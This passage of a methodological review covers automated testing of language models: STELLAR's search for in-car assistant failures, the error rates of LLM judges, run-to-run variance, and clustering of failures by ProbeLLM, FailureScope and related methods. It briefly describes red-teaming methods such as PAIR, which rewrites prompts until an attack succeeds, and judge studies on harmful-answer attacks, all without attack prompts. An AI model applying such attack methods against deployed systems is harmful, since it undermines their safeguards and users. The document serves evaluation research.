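*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a competition in which random generation was also hard to beat. Four other tools looked for questions that an assistant would answer without giving a relevant safety warning from the car's manual. Exida reached the highest failure rate, 57%, compared with an average of 28% for the random baseline, a language model that wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings. But the baseline covered 85% of the failure clusters on average, slightly more than the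 best competitor, ATLAS, at 83%.

### Errors of the automatic judge

All these counts depend at least partly on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Sorokin and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels for each type of application:

| Application | Answers with human labels | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,000 from an existing dataset | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 30, rated by 10 people at BMW | 0.71 |
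| Car control | 50, rated by 8 people | 0.96 |

Thirty answers are too few for a precise estimate. People also disagreed about the navigation answers, especially about directness, where agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A good F1 score on such a sample does not guarantee that most reported failures are real. Suppose a judge detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If half the answers in a sample are failures, 89% of the flagged answers are real failures and the F1 score is 0.84. If only 5% of an assistant's answers are failures, the same judge flags 40 real failures and 95 good answers per 1,000, so about 30% of the flagged answers are real failures.

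A search can make this worse because it generates more of whatever gets a bad score. If the judge tends to misread answers to requests that contain slang, the search will generate more of those requests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large the problem can be in attacks that try to make language models give harmful answers. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. This test was unusually hard because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, but a search also ends up with the answers its judge has flagged. One attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, looked the most successful in one comparison but was the least successful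 after a correction for false alarms.

In STELLAR's safety test, GPT-4o-mini both guides the search and gives the final verdict, so the verdict may repeat the errors that the search exploited. A second judge may not help much, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

Having people label a random sample of each method's reported failures would be more reliable. If 60% of STELLAR's 207 safety failures and 90% of random search's 77 were real, the corrected numbers would be 124 and 69, and STELLAR's advantage would shrink from 2.7 times to 1.8. Engineers' reviews at BMW confirmed that the types of failure were realistic, but did not measure what percentage of each method's reported failures were real.

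Newer language models are better judges. Negi and colleagues had 12 people rate 37 conversations with an in-car assistant. Agreement with a person was 0.68 for GPT-5-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.65 between two people. For navigation and car control, an application's data can also replace part of the judgement, for example by showing whether a window is open.

### What the features leave out

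The language model that writes the requests does not always follow the features. Two experts reviewed 50 navigation requests and considered 93.5% of them valid on average. Invalid requests can easily become false failures. In one published example, the driver told the assistant to "turn the headlights" and two of the reading lights. The assistant left the lights off, and the researchers counted this as a bias towards "off". But the request lacks the word "on", probably because of a perturbation, so a person might not have known what to do either. The same problem occurs in tests of digit classifiers when a generated five no longer looks like a five.

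Features can also be too coarse to identify a cause. BMW's assistant refused a request to "kill the fan", apparently because it interpreted "kill" as a threat. The feature list records only that the request used slang, and most slang doesn't cause refusals. An engineer could test this explanation by changing only "kill" to "turn off" in the request.

The engineer should compare failure rates on randomly generated requests with and without slang to find out whether slang in general makes failures more or less likely. Tests from the search are unsuitable for this because the search favours combinations of features that have already failed. If an early failing request contained slang and was about a bakery, many later tests will share both features.

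STELLAR also tests only single requests. Negi and colleagues give the example of a driver who asks for a route without toll roads, then without motorways, and then through a park, while the assistant keeps suggesting the same motorway. The assistant might have passed a test of the first request alone. In their experiments, the assistant lost track of earlier information in 23% of the ordinary simulated conversations.

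### When answers vary from run to run

A language model may answer the same request correctly once and wrongly the next time. STELLAR repeats whole searches, but it evaluates each request on a single answer. A request that fails with probability p passes N times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 2%, a request passes a single test 98% of the time and five in a row 90% of the time. If 900 requests each fail 5% of the time, testing each one once will produce about 45 failures, most of which will pass when repeated.

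In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 risky prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the answers were unsafe and 771 prompts failed at least once. With 150 answers per prompt, the share of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once, so the number of failing prompts depends heavily on how many times each prompt is sent.

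Some of these additional failures may be errors by the judge, which agreed with a person on 80% of 200 sampled answers. Even a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 will flag 14% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 attempts.

The text of a prompt contains some information about its risk. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of the first five answers and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Of the tenth it ranked riskiest, 41% failed later, compared with 16% of all these prompts. Features can therefore guide a search, but most of the prompts that failed later were outside the top tenth.

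Stronger models are also inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models simple tasks in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, but on average they had an 86% chance of getting all 16 attempts at a group right, with four attempts per variant. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, that chance would be 61%. The mistakes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, though the models did not fail those tasks every time.

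An engineer can use repetition to separate the effects of features, wording and chance. For one combination of features, a language model could write five differently worded requests, and the engineer could send each one ten times. If one request fails all ten times and the others never fail, its wording is the likely cause. If each request fails about three times, the features may be the cause. To test a single feature, such as slang, the engineer would then repeat the 50 runs with neutral requests and compare the failure rates.

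## ProbeLLM: tree search and clustering for language model failures

Unlike STELLAR, ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) does not require users to list the features of a request before the search begins. A language model, the generator, writes new questions during the search, and clustering then sorts the tested model's wrong answers into named groups. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call these groups failure modes, meaning recurring failures with a common mechanism or cause.

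### How the search divides its effort

ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions that the model gets wrong and grows two trees from them. In the Macro tree, the generator writes questions on new topics. To steer it, ProbeLLM clusters the questions asked so far, shows the generator a typical one from each cluster, and asks for something different. In the Micro tree, the generator writes variants of an existing question, for example by changing a name or the wording. Each round has five steps:

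1. ProbeLLM chooses one of the two trees.
2. It moves down the tree, always to the child with the highest score, until it reaches a question with room for another child.
3. The generator writes a new question based on that one, with a reference answer.
4. The tested model answers, and a judge compares the two answers.
5. ProbeLLM adds the question to the tree and updates the counts along the path.

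The score of a child v of node u is

E(v)/N(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v)),

where N counts the visits to a node and E counts how many of them produced a failure. The first term favours branches with many failures, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely visited.

Suppose that after 100 rounds, the Micro tree has produced 35 failures in 70 visits and the Macro tree has produced 12 in 30. With β = 1, Micro scores 0.50 + 0.26 = 0.76 and Macro scores 0.40 + 0.39 = 0.79, so the search explores a new topic next even though Micro has the higher failure rate. With β = 0.5, the search would choose Micro.

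Huang and colleagues want to find many failure modes with several examples of each, but the score only counts failures. Twenty variants of one failing question raise the score as much as twenty unrelated failures, so variety depends mainly on the instructions to the Macro generator. Huang and colleagues also don't compare the tree search with a generator that picks its starting points at random, so it is unclear how much the search contributes.

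### One failure from question to cluster

One published failure mode concerns chains of operations on 32-bit numbers. An invented 8-bit example shows how a failure gets there:

1. The generator writes a question: rotate 10110010 right by 3 places, flip the last four bits, and add 200 modulo 256.
2. It runs Python code to get the reference answer. The rotation gives 01010110, the flip gives 01011001, or 89, and the addition gives 33.
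3. The tested model rotates by 2 places instead of 3, does everything else correctly, and answers 107.
4. The judge, GPT-5.2, marks the answer as wrong, and GPT-5.2 also writes a description of the error.
5. An embedding model turns the question and the error description, joined into one text, into a list of numbers.
6. HDBSCAN puts the failure in a cluster with similar ones or labels it as noise.
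7. A language model names and describes the cluster. It sees a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge, each of the latter paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right.

The pairs in the last step are meant to show where the weakness ends. For example, if the model can handle two operations but not four, the description should mention the chain's length. This cluster's published name is "Bitwise Pipeline Slip & Inconsistent Verification".

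For factual questions, the generator searches the web instead of running code. A language model also checks whether each new question is valid, according to *Core Concepts* in ProbeLLM's documentation.

Five annotators judged 94% of the sampled questions answerable, 96% unambiguous and 94% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with the judge on every answer they reviewed. However, a correct answer counts as a failure if the reference answer is wrong. With 6.4% of references wrong, these false failures could make up to 8% of the failures of a model with an 80% error rate and up to 22% for a model with a 29% error rate, so the failures of strong models need more checking.

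### Failures, clusters and cost

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover exam questions (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), short Python tasks (MBPP), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The error rate ranged from 31% to 90%, depending on the model and benchmark.

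For four models, they also clustered the failures on the original benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmarks: clusters | Average size | ProbeLLM: clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

For Llama, ProbeLLM finds more clusters even though the clusters contain about 240 failures in both cases. The difference may come partly from the Micro tree. Variants of one question have similar embeddings, so the search itself creates some of the dense groups that HDBSCAN then finds. Keeping only one question from each family of variants would show how many clusters remain without this effect.

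HDBSCAN also labelled between 32% and 51% of failures as noise for the five models with published figures, so these failures belong to no named mode.

The other methods in the comparison were AutoDetect, which writes harder questions on topics where the model did badly, and PAIR, which rewrites prompts until an attack succeeds. Huang and colleagues describe PAIR as a reference point because it has a different goal. On Llama, ProbeLLM's questions had error rates of 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR. ProbeLLM also had the least noise (37%, compared with 61% and 77%). Huang and colleagues do not report how many clusters AutoDetect and PAIR found.

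With GPT-5.2 as the generator, a question costs less than 10 cents on average, so testing a model with 500 questions costs less than $50.

### Do newer models fail in fewer ways?

Huang and colleagues also compared successive models from OpenAI and Mistral on four of the benchmarks. They conclude that the failures of newer models form fewer and tighter clusters. The last column of this table is calculated from the error rates on 400 questions and includes noise:

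| Model | Error rate | Clusters | Failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 75% | 16 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 63% | 10 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 36% | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 29% | 5 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (2023) | 81% | 16 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 78% | 20 | 16 |
| Ministral 8B (2024) | 74% | 19 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 8B (2025) | 57% | 16 | 14 |

The error rates clearly fell. The number of clusters fell only for OpenAI's models, and mostly in line with the number of failures. HDBSCAN needs a minimum number of points for each cluster, so fewer failures tend to produce fewer clusters even if the failures are just as varied. Across the 12 models in the main experiment, error rate and number of clusters had a correlation of 0.86. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of clusters measures the diversity of failures, but it could also reflect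 the number of points. Clustering equally large random samples from each model, as Sorokin and colleagues did for STELLAR, would distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the question generator can also double the number of clusters with almost the same number of failures. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 had 128 failures in 10 clusters, compared with 114 failures in 5 clusters in the table. Ten clusters is as many as GPT-4o-mini had.

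The only evidence that the clusters are tighter is a UMAP plot, and UMAP tends to make clusters look tighter than they are. Newer models also tend to fail on specialised questions, such as a cluster for GPT-5.2 about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. A general-purpose embedding model may place such questions close together because they share rare technical terms. The search may also make the clusters tighter if a strong model has only a few failing questions from which to generate variants. However, the Micro tree's share of the questions was lower for GPT-5.2 (about 69%) than for GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 78%).

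### Stable clusters can have mixed causes

Huang and colleagues tested how much the clusters depend on HDBSCAN's settings by running it with 25 combinations of two of them, including the minimum cluster size. For each pair of failures, they calculated the share of combinations that put both in the same cluster. The average over all pairs that were together at least once was between 0.55 and 0.82 for the four models they tested, and they conclude that the failure modes are robust.

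A score of 0.55 does not show much stability, since these pairs were together in only slightly more than half of the combinations. The average also mostly reflects large clusters, because a cluster of 40 failures contains 780 pairs and a cluster of 10 contains 45. Small clusters are bound to change because the minimum cluster size went up to 15. At that setting, a cluster of 11 failures, a typical size in the earlier table, must merge with others or disappear.

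The test kept the embedding, the error descriptions and the generated questions fixed. The code for ProbeLLM also applies PCA before HDBSCAN, a step that Huang and colleagues do not mention or vary. These choices can matter more than the two settings. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) clusters the titles of failure modes from a competition and reports that the clusters were sensitive to the embedding model.

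Even stable clusters may group failures by topic and not by cause. Suppose there are 20 failures on bit operations and 20 on dates. In each topic, half come from counting one place too few and half from misreading an instruction. If every setting separates the two topics, the stability score is 1, but each cluster mixes the two causes equally. The counting errors are also split between the clusters, so an engineer may not notice that they reflect a general weakness.

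ProbeLLM adds the error description to the text it embeds to prevent this, but that text still includes the question. The published description of the bitwise cluster mentions rotations that are off by one, mishandled carries and invented function definitions, which are different errors on the same topic.

Leaving out the question may not be enough either. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) clusters descriptions of failures by teams of language models, and a single type of task dominated each of its 16 clusters. This is partly because the number of clusters was chosen for that reason, but finer clusters only subdivided the tasks and revealed no new failure mechanisms.

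### Clustering by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clusters questions mainly by which models fail them, and only slightly by their text. The questions come from six benchmarks, and each has a list of results from 18 models. Questions with similar lists form a cluster. When Saban used only the text, 40% of the clusters contained questions from more than one benchmark, and 45% of the questions were noise. With the results as the main input, 87% of the clusters contained questions from more than one benchmark, and 3% of the questions were noise.

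Saban then built the clusters from 17 models and predicted which clusters the remaining model would often fail in. Predictions based on the most similar model reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the 17 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is a stronger check than stability because the remaining model played no part in the clustering.

A second check is less convincing. Saban kept the clusters but shuffled each model's results among the questions, and the silhouette index fell from 0.14 to −0.085. Clusters fitted to the original data will almost always fit shuffled data worse, so it would be fairer to cluster each shuffled dataset again.

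The same models may fail different questions for different reasons. By Saban's counts, all the strong models used to select the questions failed 453 of the 500 Python tasks from MBPP and 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU. Models of this strength normally solve most of these, so a scoring error is a likely explanation. If so, some clusters that combine programming and general knowledge may reflect a fault in the test rather than a weakness in the models.

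### Testing the named modes

Huang and colleagues did not test their named failure modes on new questions. Annotators rated the descriptions 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, but they compared each description with failures from the cluster it described. They also identified a failure from another cluster among five examples 93% of the time, but this task may only require noticing a different topic.

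Training on a mixture of failures and correctly answered questions improved two models on difficult questions that ProbeLLM had found, without lowering their performance on the ordinary benchmarks. As with VISLIX, these gains are only indirect evidence and don't show that the descriptions are correct. A direct test of the bitwise mode could compare new questions with and without rotations, keeping the number of steps the same.

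Stringham and colleagues tested whether generated descriptions of failures matched known failure patterns. They used exam and school mathematics questions labelled by topic, and treated topics with high error rates as the patterns to find. A language model rated each match from 1 to 5. IntegrAI, which clusters embeddings, scored at most 3.25, and another clustering method scored between 1.67 and 4.53. Giving a language model all the failures and asking what they had in common scored up to 4.47. Embeddings should capture topics well, so hidden causes would probably be harder to find.

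*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests proposed causes of failure by changing the questions. A language model groups similar problems and compares wrong solutions with correct ones to suggest failure modes. The method then adds the suspected difficulty to problems the tested model solved and removes it from problems it failed. Each mode's effect is the change in error rate it causes, averaged over all combinations of the other modes. For example, if mode A raises the error rate from 10% to 40% on its own, and from 20% to 60% when mode B is present, its effect is 35 points, the average of 30 and 40.

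In a group of elementary algebra problems, calculating areas had the largest effect, at 0.37. Adding an area calculation also makes a problem longer, so it would be useful to compare it with adding some other step. When Yang repeated the analysis on samples of 5 to 40 problems, the lists of modes overlapped fairly well, but their ranking by importance was often unstable.

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) replaces descriptions with short programs that detect a pattern in the model's output. For a small Qwen model writing code in MLIR, a language used in compilers, three of 20 such programs caught 51.7% of the errors. One of them, which checks for three operations that do not exist in the language, caught 35%. Some errors matched no pattern. These programs can run on any number of new outputs, including correct ones, without the interpretation that a cluster's name requires.
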